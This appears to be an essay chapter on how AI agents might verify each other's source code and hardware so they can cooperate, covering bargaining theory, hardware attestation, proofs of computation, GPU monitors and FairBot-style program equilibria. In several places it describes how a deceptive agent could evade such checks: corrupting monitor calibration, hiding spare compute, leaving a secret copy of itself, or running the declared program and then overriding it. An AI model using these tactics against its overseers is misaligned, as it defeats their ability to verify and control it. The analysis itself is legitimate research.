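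An agent that reveals its design may reveal how little it would accept. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two parties dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so each would rather accept $31 than fight. If one party could read this in the other's design and could make a final offer, it would offer $31 and keep $69. In Fearon's formal model, a state that knows everything about its rival makes the largest demand the rival would accept.

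*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses disclosure when a fully informed receiver would leave the sender no better off than if it had walked away. In some equilibria, the sender does as well as it could by committing in advance to a rule about what the receiver will learn. In others, it does worse than if it could prove nothing.

A design can also expose a weakness unrelated to the bargain. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which two countries dispute a territory. The first proposes a division, and if the second rejects it, they fight. The first country does not know whether the second's army is strong or weak. The second also has a weak point in one of two places, and the first could make a sneak attack on either. The first would gain less from a correct guess than it would lose from a wrong one, so with even odds it does not attack.

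The second country could invite inspectors to see how strong its army is, but they would also learn where the weak point is, so it does better to keep them out. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that a strong country will reject, and they go to war. In this example, everyone trusts the inspectors to report accurately, and disclosure harms the second country only through what the inspectors learn.

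A design can contain valuable secrets too. The prime-seeker may have a fast way of counting primes, which a reader of its design could copy without trading for it. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that once an agent shares its source code, the other side may be able to read its private information and disclose nothing in return. Honest agents therefore have reason to act as Hotz said he would, and make their source code the last thing they show a negotiating partner. This makes an agent's refusal to share its design weaker evidence that it is dishonest.

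### Fearon's explanation of war

Fearon meant his $100 example to show why war is puzzling. Fighting costs the two parties $40 in total, so any division that gives each more than $30 is better for both. More generally, let *p* be the probability that state A wins, and let *a* and *b* be what war would cost A and B, as fractions of the prize's value. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake and they can divide the prize in any proportion, any peaceful division that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is better for both than war, so rational states should be able to find one.

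The two parties may fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win. If each were sure of winning, each would expect to gain $100 − $20 = $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. But Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. So if they disagree, at least one of them must know something the other doesn't. They could avoid a fight by sharing what they know, and Fearon set out to explain why they don't.

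His answer is that each side wants to avoid war but also wants a good deal. If A's demand depended on what B announced, B would make whichever announcement led to the smallest demand, however willing it was to fight, so A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where leaders knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate its resolve. Germany's foreign secretary had predicted such blustering three days earlier.

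States also conceal strength. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. According to Fearon, Japan had good private information about both armies and would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But Russia had no reason to believe what Japan said about its own forces, because such claims were easy to fake, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

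A state can make its threats more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, if a state unwilling to fight would hesitate to do the same. But the actions that distinguish states willing to fight from those that aren't often carry a real risk of war, so a state may have to risk the war it wants to avoid.

Fearon's second explanation of war applies even when the parties keep no secrets from each other. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can make a believable promise not to. Even if they understand each other's motives perfectly, they may have no bargain that will hold without a sheriff to enforce it. A superintelligence that disclosed all its goals could face the same problem.

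*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, accepts his conditions as necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient. In its account, explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Private information and a reason to misrepresent it make a fight between two agents possible, but they don't show that the agents will fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton apply this analysis to AI. They expect advanced AI systems to be closer than humans to the rational agents of game theory, and to make strategic decisions on people's behalf, often with private information. They mention a 2017 experiment in which Lewis and colleagues trained one agent to negotiate by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour, and another to imitate human negotiators. The first agent more often failed to reach agreement with humans. This is slight evidence about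 superintelligences, because the agent was an early one and negotiated with people. DiGiovanni and Clifton also see some hope, because computer systems might become much better than humans at showing how they work and at making promises with complicated conditions.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

In the example of the two countries, the second would admit inspectors if it could be sure that the first would not exploit what they learned. DiGiovanni and Clifton designed a game that makes this assurance possible. Each player starts with some private information, which game theorists call its type. It then submits a commitment device, which fixes both how the player will act and whether it will disclose its type to each of the others. Both decisions can depend on the devices the other players submit.

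The second country's device could admit inspectors only if the first country's device is bound to offer an acceptable division and to leave the weak point alone. If the first country submits any other device, it learns nothing, so it cannot get the information first and then decide how to use it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain payoffs in equilibrium if and only if the payoffs meet two conditions. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some combination of actions would produce them. Each player must also get at least as much as it could secure if the others joined forces to punish it while hiding their types from it. The payoffs that meet both conditions include efficient ones, where no player could do better without another doing worse.

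The device described in the proof checks whether all the other devices are the ones it expects. If they are, it discloses its owner's type and carries out its part of the plan. If one player has submitted a different device, the others punish that player without disclosing their types, because a player that knew their types might be able to avoid the punishment. The earlier devices that Peters and Szentes proposed in 2012 disclosed their owners' types unconditionally, which left the punishers open to exploitation.

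Forges had already proved a related theorem in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). Her players can make conditional commitments but cannot prove their types, so the possible outcomes must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no player could gain by pretending to be of another type. In some bargaining problems, no efficient outcome meets this requirement. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the requirement because a player in their game has to prove its type before the others will carry out the plan.

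The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Players can always prove their exact type and can never fake one. Their devices bind them, and each device can respond correctly to the others. Players also start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is, and they share a source of random signals. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present human institution or AI system has the necessary transparency and power to commit. They offer the game as an ideal standard for agents with no trusted third party.

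Even with all these assumptions, the theorem shows only that good outcomes are possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, an agent can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 0 by defecting. Mutual defection therefore meets the theorem's conditions, just as mutual cooperation does. When several outcomes are efficient, the players also need to aim for the same one, and they may disagree about what is fair.

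Like Howard's MIRROR, the devices in the proof cooperate only with the exact devices they expect. To avoid this drawback, DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that judges other programs by what they do. It sometimes discloses and cooperates without completing the check, so that the programs don't check each other forever. A player that exploits this can gain only a little. If the program skips the check 1% of the time, the gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

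One agent has to read another's device to know what it will do, but the device's code may be stored alongside the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest building agents in separate modules, so that they can expose their strategy without exposing what they know. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only the actions and disclosures that the devices had selected. If a copy tried to send out anything that another agent's device had withheld, the box would delete its contents.

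This answers part of Hotz's objection, because an agent could submit to a full inspection without handing its source code to a rival. But the agents would have to trust the box. Each would also need evidence that the copy inside matched the agent outside, which DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise as an obstacle. They add that separately developed neural networks may not be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers have planned for it.

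### Does greater intelligence mean greater suspicion?

Some people who discuss AI conflict think such arrangements become less plausible as agents become more capable. They argue that an agent can examine another agent it has built, but when it meets a stranger, it sees only what the stranger chooses to show. What it sees could always be fake, and more capable agents are better at faking. On this view, two superintelligences would trust each other less than two people do, and would probably end up at war unless they were copies of each other.

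This argument assumes that *m* in the earlier formula approaches 1 as agents become more intelligent. But *m* also depends on the inspector, whose intelligence grows as well, and the argument gives no reason to think that forgery will improve faster than detection. It also leaves out that a conditional cooperator wants the inspection to succeed. Such an agent can simplify its design, keep records and accept intrusive tests long before it meets anyone.

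Those who expect agents to make themselves checkable sometimes compare them to airline passengers. A passenger with nothing to hide needs no cunning to get through security, and the checkpoint's designers don't have to outwit every smuggler as long as they make smuggling more trouble than it is worth. With the standard payoffs, a conditional cooperator that nobody would otherwise trust could give up as much as 2 in payoff to make itself checkable and be no worse off. If many agents did this, those that did not would start to look suspicious, as in the unravelling argument.

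A superintelligence inspecting an equal has a harder task than airport security staff do. The staff have a fair idea of what smugglers carry, and an airport can recover from an occasional mistake. The superintelligence may not know what tricks are possible, and it may not be able to recover if it is deceived about a rival's intentions.

Agents that would benefit from trusting each other may also fail to agree on how to establish that trust. Suppose one has a secret weapon and demands a larger share because of it. The other asks for proof, and the first replies that proof would remove the element of surprise. Optimists suggest that the second agent could promise in advance to give a larger share if a check confirms the weapon exists. But the first agent has already revealed that there is something to look for, and the second may have to open its own code to make the promise believable. A lack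 of information serious enough to cause a war could also prevent them from agreeing on a check. Conditional disclosure would solve this problem for agents that already had the devices it requires, but DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem assumes that they have them.

Pessimists have not shown that agents must grow more suspicious of each other as they become more intelligent. Optimists have shown only that honest agents have a motive to become checkable. Deceivers have a stronger motive to appear checkable, because they gain more from misplaced trust than honest agents gain from deserved trust.

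## Checking that the description matches the machine

Suppose the coral-grower is honest and wants the prime-seeker to check its file. The decision about the processors will come from a machine that the prime-seeker did not build and does not control. To connect the file to the machine, the prime-seeker has to establish four things:

1. The program in the file is running on that machine.
2. No other program is running beside it that could take over the decision.
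3. Nobody will replace the program before the decision or, if the agents have made a lasting promise, while the promise holds.
4. The instruments that the prime-seeker uses to find all this out are sound.

A method can be good for one of these and useless for another. The soundness of the instruments comes first because everything else depends on it.

### Trusting trust

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into an executable, which the machine runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that someone can corrupt this translation without leaving a trace in the source.

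Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, planted extra code in a compiler for the C language. When the compiler recognised the source of the Unix login command, it produced a version that also accepted a password Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second piece of code. The C compiler is itself written in C, so an older version has to compile each new one. When Thompson's compiler recognised its own source, it inserted both pieces of extra code into the new compiler. He could then compile this version once and delete both pieces from the source, and every compiler built from the clean source would still contain them.

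Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who rely on tools they can't trust. He added that he could have attacked some other tool, or even microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor, where a well-hidden bug would be almost impossible to detect. So the prime-seeker could read every line of the coral-grower's file and find nothing wrong, even though a corrupted tool had turned that file into a different program, perhaps without the coral-grower's knowledge.

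Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for such corruption. In the simplest case, an inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler. The resulting executable will differ from the suspect in its bits, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the source specifies. The inspector then uses this executable to compile the same source again. If the suspect came from that source, the new executable should match the suspect bit for bit, because both come from applying the same instructions to the same text. Hidden code in the suspect would show up as a difference.

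Wheeler proved formally that the test works under stated assumptions. He also tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and used in industry, and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted. The second compiler can have faults, as long as they don't affect this translation. But the proof covers only the step from source to executable. By Wheeler's definition, an executable corresponds to its source if it behaves as the source specifies whenever the machine running it works correctly. The prime-seeker can't assume that a processor the coral-grower made works correctly.

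### Measuring the machine

An inspector can try to measure which program a machine is running, because that is a physical fact. With enough access, the prime-seeker could attach probes to the coral-grower's processors, copy their memory, reconstruct the running program and compare it with the file. But a copy shows only what was in memory at one moment. A superintelligence may run on thousands of machines, and if the prime-seeker copies their memories one after another, the coral-grower can keep moving a hidden program to machines that aren't being copied. If the coral-grower's own hardware supplies the copy, that hardware may also leave things out.

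Other measurements need less access. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI systems. The aim was to catch an operator who claims to use the chip only to run a finished model but secretly trains a model on it. Kimpson recorded the current during permitted work and used only those recordings to build a monitor that raises an alarm when the current looks different. In a day of tests, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of training, and Kimpson reports that one of them caught only 43% of cases when the operator used a disguise that was not in those examples.

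Kimpson's method depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm level using 340 five-second stretches of this work. Adding 18 stretches of training raised the level so far that the monitor missed all the training in a run where training and declared work shared the chip. Nothing revealed the failure, because the monitor raised no extra alarms and still flagged more than 99% of training that ran on its own. An operator who secretly runs training while the inspector calibrates the monitor can therefore hide later training among declared work.

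The experiment used one chip, one small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector. It is also easier to tell from a chip's current what kind of work it is doing than which program it is running. A conditional cooperator and a deceiver could run networks of the same size and draw almost the same current.

### Auditing logs

An agent can also keep a log of its calculations for the other side to audit. The prime-seeker picks some entries, repeats those calculations with the program in the file, and checks that the results agree with the log and with the coral-grower's visible behaviour. The coral-grower can send a hash of each entry as it writes it, so that the prime-seeker can detect later changes to the log. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash.

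The prime-seeker can check a random sample of the log's entries instead of repeating everything. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false, *n* random checks will all miss the false ones with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *f* is 3/*n*. After 300 checks without a failure, the prime-seeker can therefore be 95% confident that less than 1% of the entries are false, however long the log is.

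This sampling is useful for a treaty about millions of routine calculations, where a violator would have to cheat often to gain much. But in the trade of sea for processors, only one calculation matters. A deceiver can run the declared program faithfully until the last moment and then ignore it, and no earlier sample will reveal this.

Repeating the work of a neural network is also difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes audits that re-run random segments of training to check whether they approximately reproduce the claimed results. The paper warns that an operator might be able to fake results without doing the computation, so auditors would need further tests to detect fakes. Even a complete and accurate log of the declared program would not show whether a second program was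 also running.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation is evidence, usually signed by hardware, that a particular program is running on a particular machine. Typically, the manufacturer puts a secret key inside a chip, where the chip's owner can't read it. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it loads. An inspector then sends a random number, and the chip returns this number and the hash with a digital signature that only the secret key can produce. The inspector verifies the signature and compares the reported hash with the hash of the file. The random number shows that the reply isn't a recording.

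Chip makers usually offer attestation as part of confidential computing, which is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering a program while it runs. The slowdown can now be small. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that running a language model in this mode on Nvidia's B200 chips reduced output by 1–3% with well-chosen settings and by 30–40% with standard ones. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested a system on an older Nvidia chip, the H200, and found that attestation caused no measurable slowdown beyond that of confidential computing itself, which shrank as the chip processed larger batches of requests.

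Security is the greater problem. Baker and colleagues call the record of such hardware mixed at best. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the protections of leading companies, and Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies in 2024. Baker and colleagues add that owners usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) also mentions cheap attacks on Nvidia's confidential computing, and notes that the company does not claim to protect against advanced physical attacks. The coral-grower could attempt such attacks because it has unlimited physical access to its own machine.

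The signature is also only as trustworthy as whoever put the key in the chip. If the coral-grower makes its own chips, it can make one that signs anything, so the two agents would need chips from a third party they both trust. Even then, a signature identifies the program on one machine at one time. The prime-seeker would have to keep asking for new signatures until the trade, or rely on hardware that blocks changes to the program. It still wouldn't know what the coral-grower's other machines are running.

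Timing might help if there is no trusted key. Suppose the prime-seeker knows exactly how the coral-grower's chip works. It writes a program that unpacks itself in 10 seconds on the real chip but would take at least 20 seconds on any known machine that imitates the chip. As it unpacks, the program creates a secret, which the two agents then use to set up an encrypted channel. If the reply arrives in 10.5 seconds, the prime-seeker is probably communicating with the real chip, unless the coral-grower has tampered with the chip or found a faster way to imitate it, which a superintelligence might well have done.

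### Proofs of computation

With a cryptographic proof of computation, the prime-seeker does not need to trust the coral-grower's hardware. The coral-grower first sends a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash and prevents it from substituting other weights later. When it runs the program, it also produces a proof, which is data it could not feasibly have produced if the output were wrong. The prime-seeker checks the proof on its own machine. A "zero-knowledge" proof reveals nothing else about the weights, so an honest agent can use one without giving away its secrets.

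Such proofs take a long time to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an earlier system of this kind, on Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. Proving a single run took 388 seconds and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. The paper also presents a much faster method, which commits to a whole run in about 6 milliseconds and takes about 12 milliseconds to check. But it shows the verifier only the values along a path through the network, so a single check could miss an error elsewhere. It also reveals the weights along that path, and its proofs are 3.4 megabytes, while zkLLM's are 183 kilobytes.

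*NanoZK* (2026) produces separate proofs for different parts of each layer of a network. Each proof is less than 4 kilobytes, whatever the size of the layer. But the complete layers in the paper were at most 128 numbers wide, and its figure for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is a projection.

Training can be proved too, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system for proving that a model came from a declared training process. For its largest model, which had 13 billion weights, it reports that proving the operations the system covers took 130.6 seconds for a passage of 512 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Verification took less than half a second. For a model 104 times smaller, the proof took 15.7 seconds, so proving time grew much more slowly than model size. This is encouraging for larger systems, though a superintelligence could be larger still by an unknown factor.

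A valid proof shows that the program the coral-grower committed to gives a certain output for a certain input, but not that the coral-grower will act on that output. The coral-grower could run the declared program, prove that its output was "cooperate", and then let another program keep the processors. Attestation has the same problem. To solve it, the agents would need to ensure that only the declared program can control the processors, or the prime-seeker would need some way to confirm that no other program is running.

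### The spare-capacity test

The prime-seeker could try to leave the coral-grower no room to run another program. Suppose it thinks that the coral-grower has 100 units of computing capacity and knows that the declared program needs 60. It sends puzzles that should take the other 40 units to solve in time. The puzzles have to be hard to solve but easy to check, like those that cryptocurrency miners solve by searching for an input whose hash begins with a certain number of zeros. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using such puzzles to confirm that chips declared to be mining cryptocurrency really are. If the declared program still runs at full speed while the coral-grower solves every puzzle on time, the coral-grower should have no capacity left.

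This depends on the estimate of 100 units being accurate. If the coral-grower has 105, it has 5 units for hidden work. It can also free up capacity if it needs less computation than the prime-seeker expects to run the declared program or solve the puzzles.

| Situation | Real capacity | Declared program | Puzzles | Left for hidden work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the prime-seeker believes | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
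| Undeclared hardware | 105 | 60 | 40 | 5 |
| Declared program needs 10% less | 100 | 54 | 40 | 6 |
| Puzzles need 10% less | 100 | 60 | 36 | 4 |
| All three | 105 | 54 | 36 | 15 |

A superintelligence might find savings much larger than 10%. It could also pretend before the test to be slower than it is, so that the prime-seeker underestimates its capacity and sends too few puzzles.

Five units could allow a lot of secret planning. But in the trade of sea for processors, a deceiver would need far less, because an instruction to ignore the declared program and keep the processors takes almost no computing. The test limits how much hidden work an agent can do, so it is better at ruling out a large secret project, such as training another model, than at ruling out a small program that overrides the declared one.

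The test also leaves an agent with no spare capacity to respond to an attack. Even people who take the idea seriously find it hard to imagine except during short negotiations or between a strong agent and a weak one. They compare the strong agent to a feudal lord who keeps his vassals too busy with work to plot, and protects them in return.

Monfared and colleagues tested similar methods on Nvidia chips. They gave the chips several kinds of puzzle, including hash puzzles and large matrix multiplications, and found that a language model running on the same chip delayed the answers, with larger models causing longer delays. In another test, they put 60 gigabytes of random data in a chip's memory and, at unpredictable times, requested a calculation that used it. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data was in the host computer's memory instead. Running a model with 72 billion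 weights left too little room on the chip for the data, and the delay was visible.

They did not calculate how often their tests would raise false alarms or miss cheating, and they describe the results as indications of activity, not proof. The continuous puzzles also used extra power and slowed legitimate work. The memory test avoided both problems but occupied a large part of the chip's memory. An operator could also pass by sending the work to another chip of the same model, so an inspector still needs another way to find hidden hardware.

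### Building a new agent together

The two agents could build a new machine together instead of examining one that either of them already controls. People who discuss cooperation between AIs call this secure joint construction, or merging. The agents exchange proposals until they agree on a program that will make decisions for both. They then build a machine to run it, and each watches the construction to make sure the other doesn't change anything. Finally, they transfer all their resources to the new agent and shut down.

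In a simple model of this, each player sends a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each different program it receives. A player may then transfer its resources to a machine, which will choose that player's move. Suppose both players send the same program, which cooperates if both have transferred their resources to it and otherwise defects. If both do, each gets 2. If the prime-seeker keeps its resources, the machine holds only the coral-grower's and defects, so the prime-seeker gets at most 0. It also gets at most 0 if it sends a different program, so neither player can gain by changing its plan alone. However, the same is true if both refuse to transfer anything, so the model does not guarantee that they will merge.

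Some proponents think that proving one's source code and merging with another agent require the same technology. They think an agent would have to rebuild itself from scratch while a stranger watched to prove its design to that stranger.

Joint construction makes it much easier to know which program is running, because both agents have watched the machine being assembled from parts. If they build it on neutral ground, neither agent controls the site or has to let a rival into its own systems. They can also reduce the danger that Thompson described by each bringing their own compiler. Wheeler's test works well with compilers from rivals, because rivals are unlikely to have planted the same hidden code.

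Sceptics say this only moves the problem. The coral-grower could hand over the processors the prime-seeker knows about and hold others back. It could also leave a secret copy of itself running on the hidden ones, which could attack once the new agent had taken over. To rule this out, the prime-seeker would need to know everything the coral-grower owns, just as it would for the spare-capacity test.

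Supporters reply that the new agent would have the resources of both sides and would easily outcompete anything left behind. This depends on how much an agent can hide. If each agent has 100 units of resources and the coral-grower hides 5, the new agent has 195 and the secret copy has 5. If the coral-grower hides 60, the new agent has 140 and the copy has 60, which makes a surprise attack by the copy much more dangerous.

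Supporters also compare joint construction to people founding a company or states founding the United Nations. Critics answer that the United Nations can't enforce its decisions on powerful members. This fits the objection about resources held back, since the member states kept their armies.

The agents could trade sea for processors without a full merger by building a simple machine that takes control of both and exchanges them only once it has both. If one agent withheld its property, the machine would return the other's. The machine would serve as the court that the two agents lack, and neither would have to reveal what else it owned. But it could not stop a stronger agent from later taking back by force what it had traded away.

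### Simple representatives for opaque owners

After the Hotz debate, one commenter suggested that agents negotiate through programs that the other side can read to work out how they will behave. Each agent submits a program instead of a fixed choice to cooperate or defect, and has a reason to choose one that is easy to understand and pursues the agent's goals. The agent itself can remain impossible to read, so even a human could use such a program.

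Small programs are also easier to check. Two agents could build a simple chip together to run both representatives, and a proof of a short calculation takes far less work than a proof about a whole superintelligence. But these checks establish only what the representatives decided, and an owner can still betray the deal afterwards.

The commenter later argued that whether owners will respect the verdict is a fact like any other, so more intelligent agents should be better at discovering it. Both sides would also benefit from sharing information that helped them avoid a conflict. But neither point explains how an investigation would expose a dishonest owner.

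A deposit would give owners a more direct reason to obey. The prime-seeker gains only 1 by keeping the sea instead of giving it up, so it does better to obey a verdict to cooperate if disobeying would lose it a deposit worth more than 1. Because a deposit changes the payoffs, neither agent has to trust the other's intentions, but both have to trust whoever holds the deposits, which could be another machine they build together. A promise to share half the universe might require an impossibly large deposit.

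### Verification between states

The closest working comparison is how states verify agreements with each other. For two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Researchers now want to do something similar for AI.

Baker and colleagues divide the task into parts that resemble the prime-seeker's. Inspectors must confirm that each state did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to defeat, so the arrangement is only about as strong as its weakest check.

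Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent kinds of check. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that copy some of the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in such checks, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

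Much of the difficulty is again in the instruments, which either state could use for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple, public designs and take apart random samples of the devices. For analysing secret data, they propose small computing centres under joint security. The inspecting state would supply and guard the computers, and the inspected state would control what information leaves the building. The two states can also avoid sharing electronics by using an optical splitter, a passive glass component that sends a copy of the outgoing data to each side's own computer.

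Some of this technology is already in use on a small scale. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. Harack thinks confidential computing is good enough to start verifying commercial AI, but he would not rely on it to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

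For more sensitive work, he suggests that a state's hardware should produce a commitment to each calculation as it happens. The state could later bring the original data to a neutral data centre overseen by both sides. Inspectors could check there that the data was genuine by comparing it with the commitments, then run their tests without taking any secrets away. He expects a more complete system to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

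States have some advantages that the prime-seeker lacks. Only a few factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track samples from the factory to a data centre and on to their destruction. A large secret project would also need many employees, any of whom might reveal it. The coral-grower, by contrast, may make its own chips and has no employees.

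## Predicting an agent by proof

Suppose every check has succeeded, so the prime-seeker and the coral-grower each have the other's true design, and neither design will change before the trade. Each agent still has to work out what the other will do. One way is to treat the other's design as a mathematical object and prove from its text which choice that agent will make.

### Program equilibrium

Game theorists study this with games in which two owners each submit a program that can read the other's before it picks a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither owner would gain by submitting a different one. R. Preston McAfee and Howard each studied such games in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

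Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, because no program can get more than 0 against an opponent that defects regardless of what it reads. McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each found another equilibrium, in which both owners submit a program like Howard's MIRROR, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Barasz and colleagues call such a program CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one owner submits anything else, the other owner's CliqueBot defects and the owner who switched gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch.

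As with MIRROR, one extra space breaks the cooperation, because CliqueBot compares the programs' texts and ignores what the programs do. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld describes two programmers who write the same idea differently. One writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Their programs defect against each other. Programmers who can talk beforehand can avoid this by agreeing on a text.

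A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other source codes to accept. But then the programmer has to decide in advance which programs deserve cooperation, and CliqueBot can't evaluate an opponent that isn't on the list.

### Judging opponents by surface features

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong in which programs could read each other's source code. Oesterheld, speaking from memory on the podcast AXRP, says many entries looked for simple features, such as a particular word in the opponent's code. He thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. He calls the results "a little bit kind of nonsense", partly because people knew less about such games then.

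Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, entered a later tournament on the prediction market site Manifold. Entrants wrote very short JavaScript programs, and the organisers disqualified any that ran for too long. Many programs searched for a piece of text that on its own meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan thought such checks were better than nothing for a program with little time to compute. Entrants could also submit three programs each and bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards he should have submitted two that cooperated only with his third, and bet on the third.

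A word in a program's text has the same weakness as Howard's green beard, because a program can contain the word without the behaviour that usually goes with it. To avoid this weakness, the prime-seeker has to work out what the coral-grower's text will make it do.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues describe a program that does this, which they call FairBot:

```
search for a proof that my opponent cooperates with me
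if there is one, cooperate
otherwise, defect
```

The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Every program has a Gödel number, so a statement about what a program does can be written as a statement about numbers. If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require a proof that the other can prove that the first will, and so on forever. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of this question. After five minutes' discussion, around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

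They cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. His proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In what follows, □X means "there is a proof of X". According to Löb's theorem, if Peano Arithmetic can prove "if □X, then X", it can also prove X.

Let A be the statement that the prime-seeker's FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the coral-grower's does.

1. If □B, then A. This follows from the prime-seeker's text, since its FairBot cooperates when there is a proof that the coral-grower's will.
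2. If □A, then B. This follows from the coral-grower's text in the same way.
3. Suppose there is a proof of "A and B". Then there is also a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. By steps 1 and 2, A and B are then both true. So if □(A and B), then A and B.
5. Peano Arithmetic can carry out all of this reasoning, so it can prove the conclusion of step 4.
6. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B".

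So both searches succeed, both FairBots cooperate, and each owner gets 2. The derivation doesn't require the two texts to be alike, so FairBots can cooperate even if their owners wrote them in different programming languages.

Step 6 relies on Löb's theorem, whose proof shows how the FairBots avoid the endless regress. Let C stand for "A and B". Logicians can construct a sentence that refers to itself, much as MIRROR contains a description of its own text. Let Ψ be the sentence "if there is a proof of this sentence, then C".

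1. Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. In other words, there is a proof of "if □Ψ, then C".
2. Peano Arithmetic can verify any proof that exists, so there is also a proof of □Ψ.
3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of C.
4. The FairBots' texts already guarantee that if □C, then C. So if □Ψ, then C.
5. This is exactly what Ψ states, so steps 1 to 4 have proved Ψ.
6. Since there is now a proof of Ψ, C follows from step 4.

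The regress would have needed an infinite stack of statements, each about the next. A single sentence about itself replaces the whole stack.

If no proof of cooperation had existed, two FairBots could also have defected against each other and still followed their rule. They cooperate because a proof of cooperation, rather than a proof of defection, triggers their action. Critch and colleagues show this with the opposite rule. Their CupodBot (short for "cooperate unless proof of defection") defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. This rule looks more generous than FairBot's, but it does worse against a copy of itself. By the same argument as for FairBot, two CupodBots that can search for long enough find a proof that the other will defect, so both defect and get 0 each.

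Critch and colleagues think human institutions might use the same reasoning. Two organisations could inspect each other's policies and staff, then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. If each already has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, signing the document makes the prediction true, even though the document isn't an enforceable contract. They suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first switch from policies like CupodBot's to policies like FairBot's.

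### PrudentBot

Like other conditional cooperators, FairBot gives up a point against a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. A program that cooperates with everyone also cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

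FairBot should pass this test, because it defects against DefectBot, but this is hard to prove. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If the axioms of Peano Arithmetic contradicted each other, every statement would have a proof, including "DefectBot cooperates". So a proof that FairBot defects has to rule out such a contradiction, and Kurt Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

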